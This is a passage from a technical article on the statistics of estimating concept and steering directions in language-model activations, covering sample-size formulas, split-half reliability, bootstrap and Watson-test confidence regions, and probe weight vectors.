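|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 250 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
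| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

For small ρ, it takes about 1/ρ² pairs to estimate a direction to within 45° of the true one (a cosine of 0.71). Getting within 10° takes 32 times as many. Halving ρ roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed for any given accuracy, so a concept with ρ = 0.1 needs about ten times as many pairs as one with ρ = 0.3.

The same formula applies to the difference-in-means direction if ρ² is defined as the squared length of the true mean difference divided by the average squared length of the individual differences.

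The dimension d doesn't appear in the formula because spreading the perpendicular part over more coordinates doesn't change its length. But d does affect how much the result varies from sample to sample. If the noise spreads evenly, the squared length of its average has a standard deviation of √(2/(d − 1)) times its expected value. When d is 4,096, that is 2% of the expected value, so the formula describes nearly every sample. When d is 3, it is 100%, so the formula describes only a typical sample.

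This argument depends on holding ρ fixed. If κ is fixed instead, doubling a large d roughly halves a small ρ and so quadruples the amount of data needed.

Noise also makes small-sample averages too long. The length of the average of n unit differences is its limiting value ρ divided by the cosine in the table, which makes it 1.4 times too long for ten pairs with ρ = 0.3. This probably explains a result in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), where the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank as the number of contrastive examples grew, while steering improved. Steering vectors from small datasets also worked best at low strengths. This would follow if they contained more noise relative to the concept, because a higher strength multiplies both.

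### Estimating ρ² without bias

To use the formula, a researcher has to estimate ρ. The sample value R̄ tends to be too large, because the noise left in the average adds to its length. The expected value of R̄² is ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/n. Unit differences with no common direction would give an R̄ of about 0.32 with ten pairs and 0.1 with 100.

Cosines between different observations don't have this bias. If xᵢ and xⱼ are independent and each has mean ρμ, the expected value of xᵢᵀxⱼ is (ρμ)ᵀ(ρμ) = ρ². The average cosine over all distinct pairs of unit differences is therefore an unbiased estimate of ρ², whatever the shape of the scatter. Nobody needs to compute all those cosines one by one, because the squared length of Σxᵢ equals n plus twice their sum. Rearranging gives

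average cosine = (nR̄² − 1)/(n − 1).

In the grammatical-number example, the three cosines are 8/9, 4/9 and 0. Their average is 4/9, so the estimate of ρ is 0.67, compared with an R̄ of 0.79.

Dividing the average cosine by R̄² estimates the reliability, which is the squared cosine between the estimated direction and the true direction μ. The average cosine depends on the number of pairs, n, as well as on R̄, so R̄ can't be interpreted without n. If R̄ is 0.3 with 100 pairs, the average cosine is 0.081, the reliability is 0.90, and the estimated direction has a cosine of about 0.95 with μ. With ten pairs, the same R̄ gives an average cosine of −0.011, and there is no evidence of a common direction.

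An unbiased estimator of ρ² will sometimes give negative values when the true value is near zero. This is a problem only when estimating ρ or κ. *Unbiased estimation of squared concentration in the Fisher-von Mises-Langevin distribution* (2026), which uses another name for the von Mises–Fisher distribution, replaces negative values with zero before taking the square root and solving for κ. The resulting estimate approaches the true κ as the sample grows but is biased in finite samples, and the paper shows that no unbiased estimator of κ exists.

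### Split-half reliability

The average-cosine formula works only for averages. Probe weight vectors and principal components need a more general method, and psychologists have long used one to assess tests. The researcher splits the pairs at random into two disjoint halves, estimates a direction from each half, and computes the cosine r between the two estimates. (Principal components need matching signs first.)

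Each half's estimate consists of a part along μ and an independent error. In high dimensions the two errors are nearly perpendicular, so the similarity between the estimates comes only from their parts along μ. If each estimate has cosine c with μ, the cosine between the two estimates, r, is about c². This means r is already the reliability of a direction estimated from half the data.

The remaining step is from n/2 pairs to n. By the error formula, the reliability divided by one minus the reliability equals nρ²/(1 − ρ²), which is proportional to the number of pairs. Doubling the data turns r/(1 − r) into 2r/(1 − r), and solving for the new reliability gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

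reliability of the full estimate = 2r/(1 + r).

With ρ = 0.3 and 100 pairs, the directions estimated from the two halves of 50 would have a cosine r of about 0.83. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.91, whose square root is the 0.95 in the table. Even a low r of 0.5 implies a cosine of 0.82 between the full estimate and the true direction. Single splits are noisy, so it's best to average r over many random splits.

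Neuroscientists use the same calculation for the noise ceiling, the limit on how well any model could predict a noisy brain recording. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) write the ceiling for an average of n trials as the square root of signal/(signal + noise/n). Substituting ρ² for the signal and 1 − ρ² for the noise gives the error formula. They study several estimators, including √(2r/(1 + r)) averaged over random splits.

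The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that noise variance falls in proportion to 1/n. This is true of averages, but a probe trained on fewer prompts than coordinates may change in other ways with more data, so its extrapolated reliability is less trustworthy than the measured r. The formula can also fail for comparisons of whole representations. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) considers averaging several observations of a scene, such as captions, before comparing representations across modalities. If the captions differ mainly in directions along which scenes vary little, averaging raises reliability faster than the formula predicts.

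The two halves must not share data. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) correlated a language model's uncertainty about each question with how much irrelevant text changed its answers. The correlation was strong when both quantities came from the same trials, but it was 0.21 when they came from disjoint trials.

### Braun's convergence study

Braun measured how quickly steering vectors converge as pairs are added. The study used 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, and again took activations from layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 of each size, and computed the cosine between each subset's mean difference and the reference. For most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs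 and 0.95 at 150, and Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are usually enough.

These cosines are somewhat too high, because every subset came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. To see how much the overlap matters, suppose the activation differences were pure noise with mean zero and typical length s. The average of n differences would have a length of about s/√n, and the average of all N would have a length of about s/√N. Their inner product would be about s²/N, since each difference in the subset also appears in the reference with weight 1/N. The cosine would therefore be

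(s²/N) / (s/√n × s/√N) = √(n/N).

With N = 500, pure noise would score √(100/500) ≈ 0.45 at 100 pairs and √(150/500) ≈ 0.55 at 150.

When there is a real signal, the same calculation shows how to correct the score, which equals the subset's cosine with μ divided by the reference's cosine with μ. A score of 0.9 at 100 pairs corresponds to a ρ of about 0.18 and a cosine of 0.87 with μ. A score of 0.95 at 150 pairs corresponds to a cosine of 0.93. Braun's conclusion therefore still holds for most of the datasets. The correction is larger for datasets that converge slowly, where a score of 0.6 at 100 pairs would mean a cosine of 0.45 with μ.

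The spread over the 25 trials is also too small to use as a standard error. Two subsets of 150 drawn from the same 500 pairs share 45 pairs on average, and redrawing subsets doesn't show how the reference would change with new questions. Each dataset contains 1,000 questions, so the reference could have come from 500 other pairs, in which case pure noise would score about zero.

Leaving out single observations is another way to avoid the overlap. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) scores texts by projecting their activations onto the directions of mathematical concepts. If a text belongs to the set that defines a concept, Gangloff recomputes the direction without that text.

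### Concept activation vectors

Braun's study is empirical, but for probes there is also a theory of how quickly the estimate stabilizes. A concept activation vector (CAV) is the weight vector of a probe that separates examples of a concept, such as pictures of stripes, from random examples. Each new random sample gives a different vector. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) prove a result about this variation for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. They keep the concept examples fixed and let the number of random examples, N, grow without limit.

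The proof rests on four assumptions:

- Random examples surround the mean of the concept examples. In every direction from that mean, some minimum share of the random distribution lies beyond it.
- The classifier's intercept αₙ falls as the random class grows, in such a way that N exp(αₙ) approaches a finite constant.
- The weight vector converges to a fixed limit.
- The random activations have light tails, as they do if they are bounded or normally distributed.

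Under these assumptions, √N times the difference between the weight vector and its limit approaches a multivariate normal distribution with mean zero. With one more technical condition, the total variance of the weight vector (the sum of the variances of its coordinates) falls as 1/N.

The third assumption already includes the vector's convergence, so the theorem adds only the rate. The first assumption is also stronger than it looks. It fails if a concept is so distinctive that no random example lies beyond the concept's mean along the concept's own direction. Wenkmann and Garreau illustrate it with a plot of two principal components, which can't show that a condition holds in every direction.

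Their experiments included ResNet-50 for images, a small income predictor for tables, BERT and SmolLM2 for film reviews, and CLIP and LLaVA for images combined with text. For each N between 10 and 300, they computed 50 vectors from different random samples and measured their variance, then repeated the procedure ten times. In their summary, the variance falls roughly as 1/N in every modality.

The fitted curves are less uniform than that summary suggests. Each has the form a/N + b, where b is the variance that adding random examples doesn't remove. If variance fell exactly as 1/N, going from 10 to 300 examples would divide it by 30. The table shows the reduction that the fitted curves imply.

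| Classifier | ResNet-50, layer 2: fitted variance | Reduction from N = 10 to 300 | BERT, layer 2: fitted variance | Reduction from N = 10 to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 21-fold | 2.42/N + 0.000 | 30-fold |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 7-fold | 4.02/N + 0.121 | 4-fold |
| Support vector machine (hinge loss) | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 1.6-fold | 2.69/N + 0.215 | 2.2-fold |

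The difference in means follows the theory closely. For the other two classifiers, the floor accounts for most of the variance by N = 300. Samples of this size may still be far from the limit the theorem describes, or the fitting procedure may add noise. In either case, the results support Wenkmann and Garreau's advice to use the difference in means when the aim is a stable vector. This method also takes far less computation.

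A more important limit is that the theory leaves out the sampling error of the concept examples. For a difference in means, the total variance is the variance of the concept activations divided by the number of concept examples, M, plus the variance of the random activations divided by the number of random examples, N. Wenkmann and Garreau mention that a typical concept in Broden, a standard image collection, has about 50 examples. With M = 50, N = 300 and equal variance in both classes, the concept term is six times the random term. The theorem describes only the random term, and unlimited random images would reduce the total variance by only a seventh.

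Wenkmann and Garreau chose this setting because concept examples are hard to collect, while random ones are very easy to get. In an appendix they also vary the concept set size M, and find that larger concept sets give more stable vectors in all four modalities. Treating a small variance over random samples as the error of the concept direction therefore leads to overconfidence, especially when concept examples are scarce.

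### Stable vectors, unstable scores

Conclusions drawn from a CAV can still be unstable even when the CAV itself is stable. Researchers often use CAVs to calculate a TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") score. To find out whether stripes matter for recognising zebras, they compute each zebra picture's sensitivity, which is the rate at which the model's zebra output changes when the picture's activation moves slightly along the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of pictures with a positive sensitivity.

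Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the sensitivities fell as 1/N, while the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off. The score can level off because it uses only the sign of each picture's sensitivity, counting the picture as 1 if the sensitivity is positive and 0 otherwise. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) models the estimated sensitivity of one picture as normally distributed around its true value t with variance σ²/N. The estimate is then positive with probability Φ(t√N/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If t isn't zero, this probability approaches 0 or 1 as N grows, so the variance of the picture's 0-or-1 value approaches zero. If t is zero, the probability is 1/2 for every N, and the variance stays at 1/4. Averaging over many pictures may not reduce this variance, because they all share one CAV and their signs can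 flip together.

Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no vote with a smooth function of the sensitivity. One version gives the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming no prior knowledge of its value. This is easier to interpret, but under their model the score for a neutral picture is still unstable. It is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however large N is, so its variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for the yes-or-no vote. Reporting the sensitivity with a standard error avoids this problem.

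### What counts as an independent observation?

Every formula so far assumes independent observations. Prompt pairs from one template ("The boy" and "The boys", "The father" and "The fathers") share wording, so their activation differences share any effect of that wording. Adding more pairs from the same template makes the estimate of that template's direction more precise, but that direction may differ from the concept's.

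Braun repeated the convergence study with other kinds of prompt. In one kind, an instruction to show the behaviour came before one question in each pair, and an instruction to avoid it came before the other. Vectors from ten such pairs had cosines above 0.95 with the 500-pair reference for most datasets. The overlap between the ten pairs and the 500 can't explain this, since pure noise with the same overlap would give a cosine of about √(10/500) ≈ 0.14. However, the vectors from the three kinds of prompt that left the answer blank (instruction, worked examples, or both) had cosines of only 0.32 to 0.44 with one another. Across all seven kinds of prompt, the cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Ten pairs were therefore enough to find the direction for one kind of prompt, but using 500 pairs of that kind would not have brought it closer to the directions for the other kinds.

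The error formula extends to this situation. Let w be the average cosine between unit differences from the same template and b the average cosine between unit differences from different templates. With T templates and k pairs from each, the expected value of R̄² is

b + (w − b)/T + (1 − w)/(Tk).

Only b comes from the direction the templates share, so the reliability is b divided by this sum. The middle term shrinks only when the researcher adds templates. An illustrative case has w = 0.09, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.3 within each template, and b = 0.045.

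| Templates | Pairs from each | Cosine with the shared direction | Cosine if one assumes independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

One hundred pairs from 100 templates give as accurate an estimate as 5,000 pairs from five templates. The last column shows what a researcher would calculate from the average cosine over all pairs, which is most misleading when the data are least varied.

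If the data include several templates, the average cosine between unit differences from different templates estimates b without bias. Dividing this average by R̄² gives the reliability when the templates contribute equal numbers of pairs. For a split-half estimate, all pairs from a template should go into the same half. Randomly splitting individual pairs puts every template in both halves, so the similarity between the halves reflects the shared templates as well as the concept.

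Whether template effects count as error depends on the claim. Someone who wants to steer a model on one fixed prompt format can treat pairs as the sampling unit, because the target is that format's own direction. A claim about "the refusal direction" or "the truth direction" also covers formats the researcher never tried, so the sampling unit is the template. Maier and colleagues similarly distinguish repeated recordings under identical conditions, which share one signal, from recordings of different people, whose signals differ.

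The same choice arises in the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement. A cluster bootstrap draws whole groups of related observations instead of single ones. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) grouped conversations between language models by which models took part. Drawing whole groups gave confidence intervals about 1.5 times as wide as drawing single conversations, which is equivalent to losing more than half of the sample. Even the wider intervals are rough, because the comparison had only five groups, which allow just 126 different selections.

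When the right grouping isn't obvious, a researcher can try more than one. *SameFact* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to the same safety facts in different interfaces, resamples matched pairs in its main analysis. It then repeats the analysis with 43 template families as the groups, then with 51 combinations of template family and context, and then leaves out each family in turn. Its main findings held each time.

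Comparisons between concepts are also dependent, because each concept appears in many of them. Gangloff studied 101 mathematical structures, such as groups and rings, which form 5,050 pairs. An error in the vector for "group" affects all 100 pairs that include it. Gangloff therefore computed confidence intervals by resampling structures rather than pairs.

A bootstrap can measure only the variation in the data it resamples. Gangloff generated the main texts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, up to 90 for each concept, using instructions to vary the subfield, difficulty and style. Any feature of the model's writing that appears in every text about a concept would also appear in every resample, so the bootstrap would not detect it. Checking for such features requires texts from another source, such as the smaller sets Gangloff built from Wikipedia articles for 94 of the concepts.

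## How is a confidence region placed around a direction?

A confidence region is a set of directions that a rule constructs from the data. The rule has 95% confidence if its sets contain the true direction in 95% of repeated samples. On a sphere, the simplest region is a confidence cone, the set of all directions within some angle of the estimate. Some rules that work for rock magnetism fail in activation space. For example, the bootstrap can produce nominal 95% cones that almost never contain the true direction.

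### Fisher's cone in three dimensions

Fisher's 1953 paper gave a cone for directions that follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution in three dimensions. Let R = nR̄ be the length of the sum of the n unit vectors. For confidence level 1 − α, the half-angle θ of the cone satisfies

cos θ = 1 − [(n − R)/R] × [(1/α)^(1/(n−1)) − 1].

The first bracket measures scatter and is zero when all the vectors point in the same direction. The second bracket depends only on the sample size and the confidence level. For large n it is close to ln(1/α)/(n − 1), so the half-angle shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

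Paindaveine and Verdebout (2019), in *Inference for spherical location under high concentration*, use the magnetic directions of 62 rock specimens as an example. Their maximum-likelihood estimate of κ is 76.12, which implies R̄ = 0.987 and R = 61.19. With α = 0.05, the second bracket is 0.050 and the cone's half-angle is 2.1°. A typical specimen lies about 8° from the mean direction.

Paindaveine and Verdebout also derive a cone that doesn't require the von Mises–Fisher shape, only rotational symmetry and tight data:

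cos θ = 1 − (1 − q)c/(2n(d − 1)).

Here q is the average squared cosine of the angle between each observation and the sample mean direction, and c is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom (the distribution of the sum of d − 1 squared independent standard normal variables). In three dimensions c is 5.99, and the half-angle for the rocks is 2.0°. Three tests of rotational symmetry gave p-values between 0.31 and 0.84, so the symmetry assumption looks reasonable for these specimens.

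### The Watson test

A test can also provide a confidence region. Suppose a researcher names a direction m before seeing the data and asks whether the true mean direction μ could be m. Let x̄ be the average of the n unit differences and θ the angle between x̄ and m. The part of x̄ perpendicular to m has length R̄ sin θ. If m is the true direction, this part is pure noise, so the scatter of the individual unit differences predicts how long it should be. The Watson statistic compares the two:

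W = n(d − 1) R̄² sin² θ / (1 − q).

In this formula, q is the average of (xᵢᵀm)², so 1 − q is the average squared length of the unit differences' components perpendicular to m.

If the data have rotational symmetry around m, each of the d − 1 perpendicular coordinates of x̄ has a variance of about (1 − q)/(n(d − 1)). As n grows with d fixed, the distribution of these coordinates approaches a normal distribution. W is the sum of their squares, each divided by the coordinate's variance, so its distribution approaches chi-squared with d − 1 degrees of freedom. The test rejects m at the 5% level when W exceeds the 95th percentile of this chi-squared distribution.

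Inverting the test gives a confidence region made up of every direction m that the test doesn't reject. The test retains the true direction 95% of the time, so the region contains it equally often. For the rock specimens, q hardly changes across the region, so the condition W ≤ 5.99 becomes a limit on sin θ, which again gives a half-angle of 2.1°.

W has the same value for m and −m, so the inversion yields two opposite cones. A researcher who wants a direction rather than an axis should keep only the cone around x̄.

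The Wald test, a common alternative, uses the statistic W cos² θ. When the data are tight, x̄ lies close to the true direction, cos² θ is close to 1, and the two tests agree. Paindaveine and Verdebout prove that they remain equivalent as the concentration κ grows with the sample size, however fast κ grows.

The Watson and Wald tests disagree when the signal is weak. Paindaveine and Verdebout (2015), in *Inference on the mode of weak directional signals*, simulated 10,000 samples at each of several signal strengths in three dimensions, with n = 100 and n = 1,000. The Watson test rejected the true direction about 5% of the time at every strength, while the Wald test almost never rejected it once ρ was around 1/√n or smaller. In further simulations with n = 200, the Wald test almost never rejected false directions either, so a confidence region built from it is much too large when the signal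 is weak.

### Beran's bootstrap cone

Both Fisher's cone and the Watson test assume rotational symmetry. Beran describes a bootstrap cone that doesn't need this assumption:

1. Compute the mean direction of the n unit differences.
2. Draw n unit differences at random from the sample, with replacement, and compute the mean direction of this resample.
3. Record the angle between the two mean directions.
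4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times. The 95th percentile of the recorded angles is the half-angle of the cone.

The procedure assumes that resamples scatter around the sample's mean direction the way samples scatter around μ. For axes, the researcher computes the leading eigenvector instead of the mean direction and records the squared cosine, which ignores signs. The 5th percentile of the squared cosines then defines a double cone, which is a cone around the estimated axis together with its mirror image.

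Beran's theorem guarantees that coverage approaches 95% as n grows if three conditions hold. The distribution of the sample must converge to the true distribution. The squared distance between estimate and truth, multiplied by n, must have the same limiting distribution for every sequence of data distributions that converges to the true one. That limiting distribution must be continuous. These conditions hold for the mean direction if ρ is above zero, and for the leading axis if the largest eigenvalue is unique. But the theorem assumes that the dimension and ρ stay fixed as n grows, so it doesn't guarantee coverage near 95% for 100 unit differences in 4,096 dimensions.

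### Why the bootstrap cone misses

Suppose ρ = 0.1, n = 100 and d is very large. The signal and the perpendicular noise in the average vector x̄ are then both about 0.1 long, so the error formula gives an angle of about 45° between the estimate and μ.

Resampling adds noise perpendicular to x̄ and about as long as the original noise. But x̄ contains both the signal and the original noise, so its length R̄ is 0.141 rather than 0.1. The angle between a resampled mean direction and the estimate is therefore about arctan(0.099/0.141), or 35°. In effect, the bootstrap computes the error for a concept with ρ = 0.141, because it uses all of x̄, including the noise, as the signal.

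The angles vary somewhat between resamples, depending on how often pairs are repeated. Their 95th percentile is about 38°, still 7° less than the angle to the true direction. The table gives the corresponding angles for other values of ρ, with n = 100 and very large d.

| ρ | Angle between estimate and truth | Typical bootstrap angle | Half-angle of the nominal 95% cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44.9° | 35.1° | 37.9° |
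| 0.2 | 26.1° | 23.6° | 25.9° |
| 0.3 | 17.6° | 16.8° | 18.5° |
| 0.5 | 9.8° | 9.6° | 10.7° |

In high dimensions, the angle between the estimated and true directions hardly varies from sample to sample, so the cone contains the true direction either nearly always or almost never, and its actual coverage is close to 95% only by coincidence. The cone nearly always misses the true direction at ρ = 0.1 but nearly always contains it at ρ = 0.3, where repeated pairs make the bootstrap angles vary more than the real error does. The change happens near ρ = 0.2 for 100 pairs, and near ρ² = 0.43/√n for n pairs.

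The double cone for axes fails in the opposite way, by being far too wide. In a resample of 100, the most frequently drawn pair typically appears four or five times, so it contributes four or five to an eigenvalue of the (unscaled) scatter matrix. The signal that all 100 pairs share contributes only nρ² = 1 beyond the baseline of 1 from each vector's own length. The leading axis therefore swings towards whichever pairs the resampling repeated, and usually ends up around 70° from the original axis.

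### From a cone to a ring

The bootstrap cone for the mean direction is wrong because it uses R̄ where it needs ρ. In the example, the unbiased estimate of ρ² is (100 × 0.0199 − 1)/99 = 0.01. Dividing this estimate by R̄² = 0.0199 gives a reliability of 0.50, so the corrected angle is 45°.

This angle is also quite precise. If the noise spreads evenly over all dimensions, the estimated squared cosine has a standard error of about

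[(1 − ρ²)/(nR̄²)] × √(2/(d − 1)),

which is 0.011 when d is 4,096. The corresponding error in the angle is 0.6°, so a 95% interval for the angle runs from 43.6° to 46.1°. The plausible directions are those whose angle from the estimate lies in that interval, and together they form a thin ring.

The confidence region excludes the middle of the cone because the estimate at its centre, though the best single guess, is almost certainly not the true direction. If the true direction were only 20° from the estimate, the noise in x̄ would have a length of 0.141 × sin 20° = 0.048. The average of 100 unit differences with this much scatter should contain noise of length 0.1, and because thousands of coordinates contribute to that length, a value half as large is practically impossible.

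Removing the middle hardly makes the region smaller, because in 4,096 dimensions nearly all of a cone's area lies next to its rim. It matters more when a researcher wants to know how a result, such as the effect of steering, depends on errors in the direction. Trying other directions within 10° of the estimate would be misleading, as none of them are plausible. A plausible direction is

v cos θ + z sin θ,

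where v is the estimate, θ is the corrected angle, and z is a random unit vector perpendicular to v.

### The Watson test in high dimensions

The chi-squared argument for the Watson test requires n to be large compared with d. Ley, Paindaveine and Verdebout (2014), in *High-dimensional tests for spherical location and spiked covariance*, removed this requirement. Let pᵢ be the part of xᵢ perpendicular to the named direction m. They write the statistic as

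W = (d − 1) + [2(d − 1)/Σ‖pᵢ‖²] × Σ pᵢᵀpⱼ,

where the last sum runs over all pairs of different observations. If m is the true direction, the perpendicular parts have no direction in common and their inner products average zero. If m is wrong, they share a component and the inner products tend to be positive. A sample of 100 supplies 4,950 inner products, which is why the test can work with far fewer observations than dimensions.

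Ley and colleagues prove that the standardised statistic

W̃ = (W − (d − 1))/√(2(d − 1))

approaches a standard normal distribution when n and d both grow, whatever their relative speed. The observations must be independent and have rotational symmetry around m. They must not coincide with m, and the lengths of their perpendicular parts must not vary too wildly: the average fourth power of the length, divided by the square of the average squared length, has to be small compared with n. Unit differences with small ρ easily satisfy the conditions on length, since nearly all of their length is perpendicular to m. Rotational symmetry is the doubtful assumption.

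For d = 4,096, the test based on the normal approximation rejects m at the 5% level when W exceeds 4,244, compared with 4,245 for the classical chi-squared test. The new theorem therefore justifies using the old test with almost the same threshold, even though the original argument for it doesn't apply.

In the running example with ρ = 0.1 and n = 100, inverting the test gives a cone with a half-angle of 45.9°, which has the right coverage. The test rejects only large values of W̃, so the cone includes the estimate at its center. A two-sided test that also rejects very small values gives a ring from 43.6° to 46.1° around the estimate. The ring excludes the estimate because W = 0 there, which is 45 standard deviations below the value expected for the true direction.

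The lower tail also helps check the theory's assumption that the researcher chose m without using the data. If W̃ is far below zero, m probably came from some of the same prompts and shares their noise. This can happen, for example, when m comes from a probe trained on the same activations.

The Wald test can't reject any direction in this example, so its confidence region is the whole sphere. The product sin² θ cos² θ is never more than 1/4, so the Wald statistic can't exceed n(d − 1)R̄²/(4(1 − q)). Here that limit is about 2,060, less than half the critical value.

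### How weak can the signal be?

If ρ is small enough, no test can reject even a badly wrong direction. Paindaveine and Verdebout (2017), in *Detecting the direction of a signal on high-dimensional spheres*, locate this limit for von Mises–Fisher data whose concentration is unknown. It lies at a ρ of order

1/(√n d^(1/4)).

With n = 100 and d = 4,096, this is 0.0125. Well below the limit, no test that treats all directions around m alike can do better than rejecting at random 5% of the time. Above it, the Watson test is asymptotically the best such test if d is small compared with n².

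For small ρ, their results give the power of the test (the probability that it rejects a wrong direction) as approximately

Φ(nρ² √(d/2) sin² φ − 1.645),

where φ is the angle between m and μ, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When ρ is exactly 0.0125, the test rejects a direction perpendicular to μ only 17% of the time. The power rises to 80% when ρ is 0.023. The formula also gives a power of only 5% for φ = 180°, because the Watson statistic can't distinguish m from −m. In simulations with (n, d) equal to (800, 200), (400, 400) and (200, 800), the rejection rates followed the theory closely.

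Testing a direction works at a much lower ρ than estimating one. With 100 pairs, estimating a direction to within 45° takes a ρ of about 0.1. At ρ = 0.03, the estimate would typically be 73° from the truth, yet the test would reject a perpendicular direction 99% of the time. At ρ = 0.1, the test would reject a direction only 13.5° from μ in 80% of samples, even though the estimate is 45° away. The test uses only the cosine between x̄ and m, which can be measured precisely because the noise in x̄ is nearly perpendicular to any direction m that the researcher fixed in advance. Estimation is harder because it requires finding one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.

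The same sensitivity makes the test easy to misuse. Suppose m is a concept direction that another team estimated from different prompts. Sampling error may put m 20° from the true direction, and the test would then reject it even if both teams were studying the same concept. The one-sample test is suitable only when m has no sampling error.

A researcher who knew κ in advance could also test m by the length of x̄'s projection onto it, which is shorter than expected for that κ if m is wrong. Paindaveine and Verdebout show that knowing κ lowers the limit to a ρ of order 1/√(nd), or about 0.0016 in the example. But researchers don't know a concept's concentration before measuring it, and without κ, a short projection could equally mean that the concept is weak.

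### A cone for any distribution

The high-dimensional results so far all assume that noise spreads evenly around μ. Hotz and Kelma (2016), in *Non-asymptotic Confidence Sets for Extrinsic Means on Spheres and Projective Spaces*, assume only that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. Their cone has at least the stated coverage for every sample size and dimension.

The proof starts from the expected squared length of the noise in x̄, which is (1 − ρ²)/n. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that can't be negative exceeds 1/α times its expected value with probability at most α. For 95% confidence, the squared length of the noise is therefore at most 20 times its expected value. Hotz and Kelma find the largest angle that such noise could produce. If R̄² is at least 1/(αn), the half-angle θ satisfies

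sin² θ = (1 − R̄² + 1/(αn)) / (αnR̄²).

If R̄² is smaller, the region is the whole sphere. When there is no common direction, this is the correct region, and the method gives it at least 95% of the time.

This guarantee makes the region very wide. With 100 pairs, the region is the whole sphere unless R̄ is at least 0.447, so a concept with ρ = 0.3 would normally get no usable cone. With 1,000 pairs and the same ρ, the half-angle is 27°, while the actual error is about 6°. For the 62 rock specimens, the half-angle is 20°, nearly ten times Fisher's. The region is this wide because Markov's inequality has to allow for noise that is occasionally enormous. If the noise spreads evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its squared length exceeds its expected value by more than 4% only about one time in 20, so allowing for a factor of 20 is excessive. With very uneven noise, some of that allowance may be necessary.

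### Regions for probe weight vectors

A probe weight vector needs a different calculation from an average of unit differences. When the dimension is fixed and the sample is large, the fitted vector ŵ is approximately normal around its limit, with covariance matrix C. Wenkmann and Garreau's normality theorem is one such result. A region on the sphere concerns only the direction of ŵ, so the calculation has to remove its length.

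To test whether the limit points along a unit vector m, the researcher asks whether any positive multiple tm is compatible with ŵ. The relevant quantity is the smallest value, over all t > 0, of

(ŵ − tm)ᵀ C⁻¹ (ŵ − tm).

If the limit points along m, this minimum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom, one fewer than d because t is free to vary. The confidence region contains every m whose minimum is below that distribution's 95th percentile. The values of w compatible with ŵ fill an ellipsoid around it, and the region is the set of directions in which a ray from the origin hits the ellipsoid.

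Suppose that, in three dimensions, ŵ has length 5 and each coordinate has an independent standard error of 0.5. For m at an angle θ from ŵ, the minimum is 25 sin² θ/0.25, or 100 sin² θ. Setting this equal to 5.99 gives a cone with a half-angle of 14.2°. If some coordinates were less certain than others, the region would be oval. If the ellipsoid contained the origin, the region would be the whole sphere.

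For activations with d = 4,096, C has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a few hundred prompts are too few for a usable estimate of its inverse. The probe may not be well defined either. Thomas Cover's 1965 result on linear separation implies that a linear classifier can perfectly fit random labels at least half the time when there are at most 2(d + 1) examples, which is 8,194 here. When a perfect fit exists, logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution, because scaling up the weights always increases the likelihood.

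A penalty on the squared length of the weights makes the solution finite, but it also makes the fitted vector a weighted sum of the training activations. With 200 prompts, the vector lies in a subspace of at most 200 dimensions, and resampling those prompts and refitting the probe only gives other vectors in the same subspace. The limiting direction generally has a component outside it. A region that describes only the variation between refits will therefore miss the limiting direction, for much the same reason that the bootstrap cone misses the mean direction. The penalty can also change the limiting direction, in which case the region is for the direction of the penalised probe.

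A confidence region based on Wenkmann and Garreau's theorem would ignore error from the concept examples, and it could be too small even for error from the random examples. In their fitted curve for logistic probes on BERT, only about a tenth of the variance at 300 random examples shrinks as 1/N, so a region based on that part alone would be about three times too narrow.

The split-half method is more practical because it doesn't require an estimate of C. If the probes fitted to the two halves of the sample have cosine r, each lies at an angle of about arccos √r from the limit for probes of that sample size. In high dimensions, this angle again defines a ring.

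The language-model studies discussed so far express uncertainty in other ways, but a confidence region can be calculated from Braun's cosines. For a dataset with a ρ of about 0.18, a steering vector from 250 pairs would lie about 19° from its limit. If the noise spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, the 95% confidence region would be a ring between 18.6° and 19.5° from the vector. Uneven noise would make the ring thicker.

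## What if the spread is uneven or the space is measured differently?

The von Mises–Fisher model and the Watson test both assume rotational symmetry, an equal spread in every direction around the mean. Activations vary far more along some directions than along others, and activation differences probably do too. All the methods so far also assume the ordinary inner product when measuring angles, and a different inner product would give different angles.

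### A round cone for an oval cloud

Suppose 36 unit differences in three dimensions scatter around a point on the equator, with a standard deviation of 12° from east to west and 3° from north to south. Dividing by √36 gives standard errors of 2° and 0.5° for the mean direction. The correct 95% region is an ellipse that extends √5.99 standard errors each way, which is 4.9° east and west and 1.2° north and south.

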